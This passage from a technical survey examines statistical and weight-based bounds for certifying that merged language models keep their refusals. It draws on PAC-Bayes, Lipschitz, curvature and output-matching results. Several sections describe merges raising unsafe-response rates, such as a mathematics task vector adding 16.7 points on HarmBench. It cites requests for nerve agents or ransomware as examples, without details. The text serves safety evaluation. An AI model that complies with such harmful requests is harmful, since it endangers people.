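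When the list has one entry, $\ln M$ is zero and no correction is needed. This is the case for simple averaging, and for task arithmetic with a coefficient copied from an earlier project. A developer who fixed the coefficients in advance should use the binomial test, because the PAC-Bayes bound is looser to allow for tuning that did not happen. For example, the EuroSAT base model got 60 of the 100 examples wrong, for which the binomial limit on the error rate is 68.2%, while the PAC-Bayes formula gave 78.2%. The binomial limit for this unmerged model is even lower than the 70.4% that task arithmetic's certificate guarantees.

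### PAC-Bayes against a held-out half

A natural alternative is to learn the merging weights on half the sample and test the finished merge on the other half. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches for task-wise AdaMerging and found that their data-dependent prior usually gave the better certificate. They attribute this to PAC-Bayes being able to learn from the whole sample, while the split leaves only half for learning.

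Their comparison probably makes the held-out test bound look looser than it needs to be. They describe a test-set bound as PAC-Bayes with the prior and posterior both concentrated on one model, and their certificates for unmerged models follow that formula. If they used the same formula on the held-out half, the numerator includes $\ln(50/0.05) = 6.9$, whereas the standard bound for a single fixed model needs only $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.0$.

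The layer-wise result on EuroSAT suggests how much difference this makes. With 50 examples in the bound, a certificate of 48.3% implies a KL divergence of at most about 0.8, so the second half of the sample hardly moved the 196 weights. The procedure was in effect a held-out test with a looser bound. If the developer had frozen the merge after the first half and it had then misclassified 17 of the other 50 examples, in line with its test error, the binomial limit would have been 46.5%. With 11 errors, which is closer to the reported training error, the limit would have been 34%.

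*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) found similar results on small samples, using simple artificial classification problems in which both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound could be optimised. The resulting bounds were competitive with a common Chernoff test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

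### Mistral-7B and the test against chance

In their main language experiment, Kim and colleagues merged Mistral-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, one for mathematics, one for code and one for general use. They learned the task-arithmetic coefficient from 100 examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning problems. Every certificate in the main results is below 100%, so all count as non-vacuous.

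Rezk and colleagues mention a stricter meaning of "non-vacuous", under which a classifier's certificate must also be lower than the error of random guessing. Many BBH tasks are easy to guess, and eight of the 23 have only two possible answers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a proposed successor, is designed so that random guessing succeeds much less often.

The table applies the stricter test. It takes chance accuracy to be 1 divided by the number of options, as in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which explains the scoring on a leaderboard of open models. For tasks whose names don't give the number of options, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists six for ruin names and eleven for geometric shapes, and *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, gives a movie-recommendation question with four. The number varies among questions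 on coloured objects, up to 18. Errors are in per cent, and a negative margin means the certificate is worse than guessing.

| Task | Options | Chance error | Test error | Certified error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | up to 18 | up to 94.4 | 54.1 | 73.0 | up to 21.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 4 | 75.0 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 20.7 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
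| Boolean expressions | 2 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 36.8 | 13.2 |
| Sports understanding | 2 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 11 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 89.7 | 1.2 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 7 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 | −6.1 |
| Ruin names | 6 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 | −6.9 |
| Navigate | 2 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 58.4 | −8.4 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 5 | 80.0 | 70.3 | 88.7 | −8.7 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 2 | 50.0 | 39.2 | 60.3 | −10.3 |
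| Causal judgement | 2 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 65.5 | −15.5 |
| Tracking objects, 3 objects | 3 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 84.0 | −17.3 |
| Formal fallacies | 2 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 | −17.8 |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 3 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 86.0 | −19.3 |

Nine of the 15 certificates allow a higher error rate than random guessing would produce. On logical deduction with five objects, for example, the certificate bounds the merged model's error at 88.7%, while guessing gives 80%. On two of the nine tasks, the measured test error was also above chance. The image certificates do better by this standard, since EuroSAT and MNIST have ten classes each and guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

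Merging contributes little to three of the six certificates that beat chance. The unmerged Mistral-7B got 21, 19 and 27 of the 100 examples wrong on hyperbaton, Boolean expressions and sports understanding. The binomial upper limits on its error rate are 28.8%, 26.6% and 35.3%, all lower than the merged model's certificates. Kim and colleagues report higher limits for the unmerged model because they used the PAC-Bayes formula.

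On other tasks, the base model's failures exaggerate the gain from merging. The base model got every question on formal fallacies wrong, although the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid" and guessing would have been right about half the time. It was probably not answering in the required form, so the fall in error to 43.3% after merging may largely reflect the model learning to give one of the two answers.

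Some of the test errors are rough estimates. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) counts 187 causal-judgement questions in BBH. Setting aside 100 for learning leaves 87 for the test, so the measured error of 45.1% has a standard error of about 5 points.

Kim and colleagues selected the 15 tasks from a set of 27. They say they chose those on which merging improved on the base model, and they attribute the other cases to failures of merging rather than certification. Their full results, in an appendix, don't quite fit this. Merging lowered the error from 100% to 80.5% on spotting translation errors and from 98.7% to 88.8% on tracking seven objects, but the main results omit both tasks, whose certificates were vacuous. They included Boolean expressions even though its test error was 24.7% both before and after merging. Across all 27 tasks, ten certificates were vacuous.

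The appendix also covers merges of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three fine-tuned models. None of the certificates on the eight two-option tasks was below 50%. The lowest was 55.6% on Boolean expressions, where the test error was 36.3%.

The experiment most closely related to safety used 1,000 tweets to learn merging weights for hate-speech detection, again with Mistral-7B. With 1,000 examples, the fixed term in the bound adds only about 7 points, and Kim and colleagues report a non-vacuous certificate. They plot the results but don't give the numbers in the text. The certificate bounds the share of tweets that the model misclassifies, so it would be relevant to a merged guardrail but not to how often a merged chat model produces hateful text.

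### Which merging recipes fit

PAC-Bayes bounds include a penalty for whatever the sample determines. The table shows how this penalty grows for seven CLIP parent models if learning moves every merging weight by 0.2. The last two columns give the percentage points that the simpler bound adds to the training error.

| What the sample determines | Number of weights | KL | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
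|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for the whole merge | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 2.5 |
| One per parent | 7 | 2.8 | 23 | 2.7 |
| One per layer of each parent | 196 | 78 | 66 | 6.7 |
| One per parameter of each parent | 616 million | 246 million | over 100,000 | over 10,000 |

Merging recipes with one coefficient, or one per parent model, easily get a useful PAC-Bayes bound. Recipes with one coefficient per layer need more data, a data-dependent prior or a search that keeps the weights near the prior. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for a layer-wise merge is only about 4 points larger than for a single coefficient. Recipes with a separate weight for every parameter don't get a useful bound at any realistic sample size, unless learning barely changes the weights or controls them all through a few numbers.

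TIES belongs in the first row even though it makes a separate decision about every parameter, because it trims the changes and chooses their directions using only the parent models. Only the final coefficient depends on the sample. DARE also qualifies because it drops entries at random. If a developer instead chose which parameters to keep based on which choice gave fewer unsafe responses in the sample, the bound would have to account for that choice.

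The finite version suits greedy soup because, with seven parents, greedy soup can return at most 127 different averages, one for each non-empty subset. A binomial limit with $\delta/127$ therefore covers them all. The developer has to count every setting that the sample helps to choose. If the same examples also decide between four trimming thresholds, the count rises to 508.

AdaMerging, in its original form, learns its coefficients from unlabelled inputs. If those inputs are not from the certification sample, the learned coefficients, even the layer-wise ones, count as fixed in advance. The developer can then use the binomial test without a penalty for the number of coefficients.

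### Replacing task errors with unsafe responses

A developer could apply either bound to safety by scoring each response 1 if the judge labels it unsafe and 0 otherwise. This would give a certificate for the average unsafe rate of merges drawn from the posterior. Kim and colleagues didn't run this experiment or report any results on refusals.

Minimising unsafe responses alone would be a poor way to choose merging weights, because a model that refuses everything would score best. A developer would therefore want a second certificate for the skill the merge is supposed to add. Because each bound holds for every posterior, both certificates can apply to the same merge. Allowing each a 2.5% chance of error adds only 0.7 to the numerator.

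A different prior may also suit a safety merge. Kim and colleagues start from equal weights for all parents, which makes sense when any of them might help. Someone adding a mathematics skill to an aligned parent could instead centre the prior on that parent, with a weight of 0 for the mathematics task vector. With a variance of 0.05, raising that weight to 0.6 would add 3.6 to the KL divergence. Small weights would add little, but the evidence of safety would still come entirely from the sampled responses.

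To certify alignment degradation, the developer can use a loss that equals 1 when the merged model fails where the aligned parent succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Degradation never exceeds the rate of these regressions, so a PAC-Bayes bound on that rate also bounds the average degradation of the sampled merges.

The PAC-Bayes certificates would be looser than those from a simple split. The table compares the two, in per cent, at 95% confidence and with the same share of unsafe responses. The KL divergence is set to 4, close to the figure for seven learned weights on EuroSAT.

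| Unsafe responses in the sample | Prompts | PAC-Bayes, all prompts | Learn on half, test on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| None | 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4% | 300 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

In the first row, the fixed term alone makes the PAC-Bayes limit looser than the split's. Even with a KL divergence of zero, 300 safe responses would give a PAC-Bayes limit of 2.9%. With no unsafe responses and $\delta = 0.05$, this version of the bound can beat the split only when there are fewer than about 20 prompts. Its remaining advantage is that the weights can be learned from the full sample, which may produce a safer merge, but the unsafe rate has to fall by enough to offset the looser limit.

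The random draws are a larger obstacle for safety than for accuracy. A developer normally ships the merge at the centre of the posterior, and a bound on the average over the surrounding merges does not limit the unsafe rate of that one. Shipping a single merge drawn at random gives only a weak guarantee. If the certified average is 4.2%, Markov's inequality still allows up to a one-in-ten chance that the chosen merge has an unsafe rate of 42% or more. The developer can instead freeze the central merge and test it on fresh prompts, but then the certificate comes from the binomial test, and PAC-Bayes has only guided the search.

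The certificate covers only the distribution the prompts were sampled from, as does any test on sampled prompts. Kim and colleagues call accuracy on new data from that distribution "the first of many requirements" for trusting a system in high-stakes use.

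## Bounds from weight distance and curvature

All the certificates so far require a developer to collect responses and judge them. A bound based on the weights might avoid that work, because anyone with the model files can compute how far a merged model is from its aligned parent. If a small change in the weights can cause only a small change in behaviour, a short enough distance guarantees a small loss of safety. It is hard to determine how much behaviour can change within a given distance.

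### From distance to a change in behaviour

Write $d = \theta_M - \theta_A$ for the displacement from the aligned parent to the merged model. The formula for a merge gives

$$d = (\lambda_A - 1)\,\tau_A + \sum_{j \neq A} \lambda_j \tau_j ,$$

which is the part of the aligned parent's task vector that the merge removes, plus everything it adds from the other parents.

Let $R(\theta)$ be any measure of safety that varies smoothly with the weights, and follow the straight line from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_M$. The change in $R$ over each short step is at most the length of the gradient (the slope in the steepest direction) times the length of the step. If the gradient is never longer than $K$ along the way, adding up the steps gives

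$$|R(\theta_M) - R(\theta_A)| \le K\,\|d\| .$$

This is a first-order or *Lipschitz* bound, and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant.

In the earlier example layer from Choudhary and colleagues' two Gemma parents, the changes have lengths 1.2 and 0.3 and are at right angles, so averaging puts the merged layer 0.62 from the refusing parent's. If only that layer differed, guaranteeing at most 5 percentage points of degradation would require $K$ to be at most 0.08, or 8 percentage points per unit of distance.

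Measurements can prove that a proposed $K$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. When Hu and colleagues merged a Gemma chat model a tenth of the way toward the base model, it lost 28.2 points on ToxiGen. If that drop is real, $K$ must allow a loss of at least 28.2 points for each tenth of the distance. The chat model scored 86.4, so even the smallest $K$ that fits the measurement allows the whole score to be lost at about 31% of the way, and the bound is vacuous for any merge that moves further.

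### Applying the bound to the unsafe rate

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) apply this inequality to the unsafe rate in fine-tuning rather than merging. They use evolution strategies to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. This method tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn a higher reward. With each update, an anchor also pulls the weights 0.5% of the way back to the starting model.

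If no update direction is longer than $\Gamma$, the weights are at most $0.053\,\Gamma$ from their starting values after 150 updates, compared with $0.075\,\Gamma$ without the anchor. Multiplying this distance by $K$ gives an upper bound on the change in the unsafe rate. But Latif and colleagues estimate neither $K$ nor $\Gamma$, and they could not measure the distance because the released files did not include the trained weights. For a merge, the developer can compute the distance directly, so there is one fewer unknown.

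They describe the result as "not a safety certificate" because it limits improvement as much as deterioration. That limit is a problem when the starting model is unsafe, as theirs was. A developer who starts from a well-aligned parent would be content to stay close to it, so for that developer the missing constant is the more serious obstacle.

The inequality also assumes that the unsafe rate varies smoothly with the weights, which fails under greedy decoding (temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token). Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 2.000 and the first word of a compliant answer scores 1.999. A weight change that raises the second score by 0.002 relative to the first replaces the refusal with compliance. The probability of an unsafe response to that prompt can then jump from 0 to 1, and no finite $K$ can bound such a jump.

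With sampling at temperature 1, the same change would lower the refusal's probability only from 50.025% to 49.975%, if these were the only two options. The effect grows as the temperature $T$ falls. With two tokens, the probability changes by at most $1/(4T)$ per unit of score, which is 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 25 at 0.01. Averaging over many prompts smooths the jumps under greedy decoding, but a valid constant still requires a limit on how many prompts are close to a tie.

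Sampling doesn't make the constant small, because changes accumulate over a response. If a merge moves at most 0.1% of the probability between tokens at each step, the chance of an unsafe response can change by up to 30 percentage points over 300 tokens.

Like the held-out test, the bound holds only for fixed generation settings. When Latif and colleagues turned on Qwen3-1.7B's "thinking" mode, which makes the model write out its reasoning first, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with identical weights. Even with fixed settings, the run-to-run variation that Larsen found at temperature 0 violates the bound, which allows no change when the distance between models is zero. Latif and colleagues ran one OLMo 3 checkpoint twice with greedy decoding, and it gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of one benchmark's prompts in one run and 3.0% in the other. Only 63% of the responses were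 identical.

### Worst cases multiply across layers

One could try to prove a value of $K$ from the network's architecture. Each layer can stretch a difference in its input by at most some factor, and the next layer can stretch the result again, so the factors multiply. With an invented factor of 1.5 for each of 32 layers, the product is

$$1.5^{32} \approx 430{,}000 .$$

A difference of 0.001 entering the first layer could then grow to 430 at the output, an amplification of 430,000. If $K$ were that large, the bound on the unsafe rate would be vacuous at any distance above 0.0000023. By comparison, averaging moved the Gemma layer discussed above by 0.62.

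The product is so large because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as it can. To grow that much, a real difference would have to leave each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The product is also very sensitive to the factor per layer. A factor of 1.1 gives a product of 21, while a factor of 2 gives 4.3 billion.

### Curvature and the cross term

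The Lipschitz bound treats every direction in weight space alike, although some changes to the weights hardly affect refusals. A second-order expansion takes direction into account. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a smooth safety loss, such as the average negative log-probability of a safe reply. Let $g$ be its gradient at the aligned parent and $H$ its *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Then

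$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_M) = \mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d + \text{remainder}.$$

When the merge combines the aligned parent with one other parent $B$, the curvature term expands into three parts:

$$d^\top H d = \lambda_B^2\, \tau_B^\top H \tau_B + 2(\lambda_A - 1)\lambda_B\, \tau_A^\top H \tau_B + (\lambda_A - 1)^2\, \tau_A^\top H \tau_A .$$

The term with $\tau_B$ twice is the increase in loss from adding the other parent's changes, and the term with $\tau_A$ twice is the increase from shrinking the aligned parent's own. The *cross term*, which contains both task vectors, measures their interference. Averaging makes $\lambda_A - 1$ negative, so the cross term raises the loss when the two vectors conflict, as measured by $H$. It disappears if the merge keeps the aligned parent at full weight, but a third parent $C$ would still add another cross term, $2\lambda_B\lambda_C\,\tau_B^\top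 H \tau_C$. In the earlier two-weight example, the product $ab$ that makes the merge unsafe is purely a cross term when expanded from the base model.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, turns this expansion into an upper bound on the increase in loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_M) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_A) \le \tfrac12\,\Omega + \epsilon_g \|d\| + \tfrac{\rho}{6}\,\|d\|^3 ,
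\qquad \Omega = d^\top H d .$$

The constant $\epsilon_g$ bounds the length of the gradient at the parent, which allows for training that stopped short of a minimum. The constant $\rho$ bounds how quickly the Hessian changes. The result assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and that $\rho$ holds throughout a region containing the base model, the parents and the merge. It applies to any loss that meets these conditions, and Moayedikia uses it for each parent's own task loss.

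If the loss is exactly quadratic, the other two terms vanish and $\tfrac12\Omega$ equals the increase in loss. This case shows why the angle between two task vectors is a poor guide to interference. In a model with two weights and $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$, the loss is 100 times more curved in the second weight. If the aligned parent's task vector lies along the first weight, adding another task vector of length 1 at full strength raises the loss by 0.05 when the two vectors point in the same direction and by 5 when they are at right angles.

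The gradient term needs more attention for safety than for an ordinary task. A parent is near a minimum of its training loss, which for a chat model usually covers helpfulness as well as refusals. The gradient of a pure safety loss may still be large there. If it is, the first-order term outweighs the curvature term for short displacements, and $\epsilon_g$ is the constant that matters most.

### How tight the interference bound is

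Moayedikia tested the bound on logistic regression with 15 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The experiment added $s$ times one model's task vector to another trained model, across 40 cases. The table gives the medians.

| Scale $s$ of the added task vector | Error of the curvature term alone | Full bound divided by true increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.8 |
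| 2 | 38% | 2.5 |

A bound within a factor of two at full strength would be useful if it carried over to language models, but there are two obstacles even in principle. Moayedikia estimated $\rho$ as the largest value at 60 points on the line, which could miss a higher value between them. The second obstacle is size, since the full Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

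Dropping the terms with unknown constants leaves the curvature term as an estimate, which Moayedikia proposes as a screen to run before merging. This estimate is not an upper bound, and on logistic regression it was below the true increase in at least two thirds of cases at every scale.

A larger experiment used BERT-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks and merged in pairs. Moayedikia replaced the Hessian with a running average of squared gradients that the training algorithm already keeps. Over 240 evaluations, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual increase in loss was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The plain squared distance had a higher correlation, 0.39.

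Much of the 0.30 correlation came from pooling merges at two different merging weights. Among merges with the same weight, the correlation was 0.16 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.04 at a weight of 1, so the prediction was almost no help in choosing between them. The typical increase in loss was about 2,500 times the prediction, though the predictions had an arbitrary scale. In 73 of the 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower loss than the fine-tuned parent, which cannot happen in a quadratic model of the loss with the parent at its minimum. Moayedikia could not determine whether the error came from the substitute for the Hessian or from the quadratic model itself.

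The paper also proposes limiting interference during fine-tuning by adding a penalty, with coefficient $\mu$, that grows with the squared distance from the base model, weighted by the base model's curvature. The penalty starts at zero, so if a run lowers the total objective, the final penalty cannot exceed the fall in task loss. The squared weighted length of the task vector is therefore at most $2/\mu$ times that fall. Bounding $\Omega$ also requires a constant $c$ such that no task's curvature exceeds $c$ times the base model's in any direction.

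On logistic regression, $c$ was between 2.4 and 5.4, and the limit on $\Omega$ was 17 to 220 times too high. A strong penalty also keeps each parent from reaching its own minimum, which brings back the first-order term. At $\mu = 7.9$, that term was 22 times larger than the curvature term, so the limit covered only a small part of the loss increase. Moayedikia's runs on BERT used penalties too weak to change the task vectors, so the method remains untested at that scale.

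### A bound on the average over tasks

Moayedikia compares the interference bound with one from *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which treats a merge as a *Fréchet mean*. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) defines this as the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to a set of other points. With ordinary distance, it is the weighted average. Lu and colleagues measure the distance to each parent with the Hessian of that parent's loss, so moving in a sharply curved direction counts as moving further.

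In the earlier single-weight example, simple averaging let the mathematics parent's change of 0.002 outweigh the aligned parent's change of −0.001. If the aligned parent's loss is nine times more curved in that weight, the Fréchet mean is

$$\frac{9 \times (-0.001) + 1 \times 0.002}{10} = -0.0007 ,$$

which keeps most of the aligned parent's change.

To make the computation feasible, the method looks for the merge only within a subspace built from the main directions of the task vectors. The bound has the form

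$$\sum_t \lambda_t \big[\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_M) - \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)\big] \le \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{E}\big)^2 + O\big(\max_t \|\theta_M - \theta_t\|^3\big).$$

Here $V$, the Fréchet variance, is the weighted sum of squared distances from the merge to the parents within the subspace. The residual energy $E$ measures the part of the parents' changes that lies outside the subspace, which the method discards.

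The paper states no constant for the remainder, so the formula gives no numerical bound even if every Hessian is known. The paper assumes only that the losses are twice continuously differentiable and that each parent is at a local minimum. A cubic remainder also requires a limit on how fast the Hessian changes, which Moayedikia assumes explicitly.

The left-hand side is also an average over tasks, so the bound allows a larger increase on a single task. With $V = 0.04$ and $E = 0.01$, the main term is 0.045. If safety is one of five equally weighted tasks, its loss could rise by 0.225 while the other four stayed the same. On the smallest of three vision models, Lu and colleagues' merge had an average accuracy of 83.3% across eight image tasks but only 66.5% on its worst task. Moayedikia's bound avoids this problem by covering each task separately.

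Lu and colleagues state the theorem for Fréchet means, but they tested different merges. Averaging over eight tasks made the changes too small, so they multiplied the result by eight, and they report that this worked better for every vision model and subspace size. The same kind of inequality would hold at the rescaled point, but $V$ would no longer be at its minimum. The point that minimises the quadratic model of the loss was therefore not the best merge, possibly because they replaced the Hessian with squared gradients, as Moayedikia did on BERT.

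### Task vectors as gradients

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, compare task arithmetic with training one model on all the tasks together. Suppose each parent takes a single step of gradient descent from the base model, using all of its data and a step size $\eta$. Its task vector is then exactly $-\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0)$. Adding up the task vectors with coefficient $\alpha$ gives

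$$\theta_M = \theta_0 - \alpha\eta \sum_t \nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0),$$

which is one step of joint training with step size $\alpha\eta$.

The two procedures produce different weights in later steps because each parent follows the gradient at its own weights rather than at shared weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between the resulting weights is $\eta^2 C$ plus terms of order $\eta^3$. The vector $C$ consists of products of each task's Hessian with gradients, including those of other tasks, so it arises from the same interaction as the cross term.

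Their bound on the length of $C$ shows how quickly worst-case constants grow. It depends on the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, and for the common ReLU activation it grows with the fourth power of that product. With 32 layers and the invented factor of 1.5 per layer, the fourth power is about $3 \times 10^{22}$. Even a step size of 0.00001 ($\eta^2 = 10^{-10}$) would leave a factor in the trillions. The formula for smooth activations seems to omit a term, because it gives zero curvature for a one-layer linear classifier, whose cross-entropy loss is in fact curved.

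The experiments on seven image benchmarks support the general claim more strongly than the bound does. Gradients from the first five epochs (passes through the data) had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, and merging parents trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent, but developers normally use small batches and optimisers such as Adam.

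Even a gap of zero would not limit alignment degradation, because it would mean that the merged model behaves like one trained jointly on every parent's data. If one parent learned to comply with every request, the jointly trained model would learn to do so too.

### When a local estimate becomes a bound

Worst-case constants cover every direction at every point in a region, but a merge moves the weights along a single known line. The slope along that line may be far smaller than the product over layers, and a developer can measure it at as many points as the budget allows.

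The measured slopes give a bound only if the slope between the measured points is also limited. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and the points are $h$ apart, the true maximum exceeds the largest measured slope by at most $Mh/2$. But $M$ is a worst-case bound on curvature, and proving it from the architecture again requires multiplying bounds across layers. The developer also needs to allow for sampling error, because slopes averaged over a few hundred prompts differ from the average over the whole distribution. The binomial formula doesn't apply to this error, since slopes are not yes-or-no outcomes.

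For a single merge, the held-out test is a much simpler alternative to computing these bounds. A developer who can measure slopes on safety prompts already has the merged model and the prompts, which are all the test requires.

A proven slope would be more useful for certifying a whole range of merging coefficients. Suppose the unsafe rate cannot change by more than 50 points per unit of the coefficient, and the developer certifies merges at intervals of 0.1. Every coefficient in the range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its limit is at most 2.5 points above the limit certified for that tested merge. If the slope were as steep as Gemma's fall on ToxiGen, this difference would be up to 14 points.

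### Matching outputs on calibration inputs

*Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (Evans, Etheridge et al., ICML 2026) compares models' outputs instead of the distance between their weights. The method records each parent's outputs on calibration inputs for its own task. It gives every row of every task vector in one layer its own coefficient, then looks for the coefficients that minimize the squared error between the merged model's outputs and the parents'.

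In a linear network, the outputs depend linearly on the coefficients, so minimizing the error is a convex problem, and a solver can find the allowed coefficients with the lowest error on the calibration inputs. Those coefficients are guaranteed to do at least as well on these inputs as simple averaging or task arithmetic with a coefficient between 0 and 1, since both are allowed choices.

Evans and colleagues also derive how much error must remain. Let $b_j$ be the difference between the base model's output and the target output on input $j$, and let $P$ project onto the output directions that the merge can change. The remaining share of the squared error is

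$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \|P\,b_j\|^2}{\sum_j \|b_j\|^2} .$$

If the directions the merge can reach contain 80% of the squared difference, at least 20% of it remains after merging. This calculation allows a separate correction for each input, but an actual merge must use the same coefficients for all inputs. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the merge's error, while a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

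For real networks, the team approximates the layers after the merge as linear and runs a fixed number of gradient steps instead of solving the problem exactly. The method still had the lowest squared error on all four image datasets in the main experiment, and the best average accuracy. This is good evidence that the method works on inputs similar to the calibration data, but the theorem does not cover even those inputs.

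Safety prompts are further from the calibration prompts. The team's language experiment merged a mathematics model, a code model and an instruction-following model, with 30 to 100 calibration prompts for each task. Suppose one row of the aligned parent's task vector affects the output only on harmful requests. Its coefficient does not affect the error on mathematics and code prompts, so the solver would leave it at its starting value. If the solver starts from simple averaging, as in the team's image experiments, a merge of three parents would keep only a third of that row's change. The merged model's refusals could then be much weaker even if the calibration error were zero.

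Adding harmful requests to the calibration set would help the merge retain refusals, but those requests would then be training data. One of the team's small experiments fitted 640 coefficients to 500 inputs. If each coefficient moved by 0.2, the simpler PAC-Bayes bound, with the variance that Kim and colleagues used, would add about 52 percentage points to the error on those inputs. A small squared error does not guarantee a refusal even on the calibration prompts, because greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token, and a tiny error can change which of two nearly equal tokens scores higher.

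## Guarantees under simplified assumptions about tasks

Weight-distance bounds rarely give a usable number because they allow for the worst behaviour a network could show anywhere near its current weights. Assuming a simpler network or simpler tasks rules out much of that behaviour. Under some of these assumptions, alignment degradation is provably zero, but the guarantee applies to a real merge only to the extent that the assumptions hold for it.

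### Task vectors that affect only their own inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined precisely what it means for task vectors not to interfere. Give each task $t$ a set of inputs $D_t$, with no input shared between tasks. A network $f$ has the *task arithmetic property* if, for all merging weights in some range,

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0 + \lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in no } D_t. \end{cases}$$

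On a task's own inputs, the merged model behaves as if the developer had added only that task's vector. On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it behaves like the base model.

Suppose the base model is a safety-trained chat model that also serves as the aligned parent, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. On a prompt outside every $D_t$, the merged model gives every possible next token the same score as the aligned parent does. With the same generation settings, the two models then have the same probability of an unsafe response. If all the safety prompts lie outside the tasks' inputs, it follows that

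$$U_D(\theta_M) = U_D(\theta_A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_D = 0,$$

however many parents the merge has and however long their task vectors are.

Degradation is at most the share of safety prompts that fall inside some $D_t$, so if 3% do, it is at most 3 percentage points. The developer can also measure the merged model's behavior on those prompts without testing the merge. With $\lambda_t = 1$, the merged model is identical to parent $t$ on $D_t$, so a certificate for that parent on those prompts carries over. Parents' certificates don't carry over in general, as the earlier $(a,b)$ example showed.

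Unfortunately, the prompts that matter most are likely to fall inside $D_t$. A parent trained on chemistry questions is supposed to answer new chemistry questions better, so its $D_t$ has to include questions it never saw in training. One such question is a request for a nerve agent synthesis. The same applies to a request for a lethal drug dose if the parent learned medicine, or for ransomware if it learned to code. Restricting $D_t$ to harmless chemistry questions would exclude the harmful ones, but the property would then require fine-tuning to change the answer to one question about a reaction and leave the answer to a nearly identical one unchanged. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning enforces this.

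The ban on shared inputs is also a problem when the merge includes a safety parent. A request for ransomware is an input for both the coding parent and the safety parent, so the definition doesn't apply to that pair. In a language model, $x$ also includes the text generated so far, so an $x$ that starts outside every task can become one of the coding parent's inputs once the response contains a line of code.

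Ma and colleagues' results show that a task vector can change how a model responds to harmful requests that don't resemble the task. Adding a mathematics task vector to Mistral-7B raised its unsafe rate on HarmBench by 16.7 points. If the vector affected only mathematics problems, the rate would not have changed.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how nearly the property holds with a *disentanglement error*. For two tasks, it adds up how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the model with only the relevant task vector:

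$$\xi(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Pr_{x \sim D_t}\big[f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t) \ne f(x;\theta_0+\lambda_1\tau_1+\lambda_2\tau_2)\big].$$

For CLIP vision models, the error was small near the base model and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. But the error was measured only on the two tasks' own inputs. It doesn't show whether the merged model matches the base model on all other inputs, which is the half of the property that the zero-degradation result depends on.

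Their forgetting experiments come closer to testing that half. They subtracted a task vector from CLIP and used ImageNet, a general image dataset, as a control. If the property held exactly and ImageNet's images lay outside the task's inputs, ImageNet accuracy would stay the same at any coefficient. In practice, they had to choose a coefficient that kept about 95% of that accuracy, and on the smallest model it fell from 63.4% to 60.7%.

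The property also depends on pre-training. When models with the same architecture were fine-tuned from random weights, they averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. A developer therefore can't infer the property from the architecture and has to measure it for each base model.

### Models that are linear in their weights

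A different assumption gives a guarantee even when tasks share inputs. Suppose that for a fixed prompt $x$, the network's outputs are linear in its weights, and that a single linear score decides whether the response is safe. The score could be the refusal's first token score minus the compliant answer's. Then

$$s(x;\theta) = s(x;\theta_0) + g_x \cdot (\theta - \theta_0),$$

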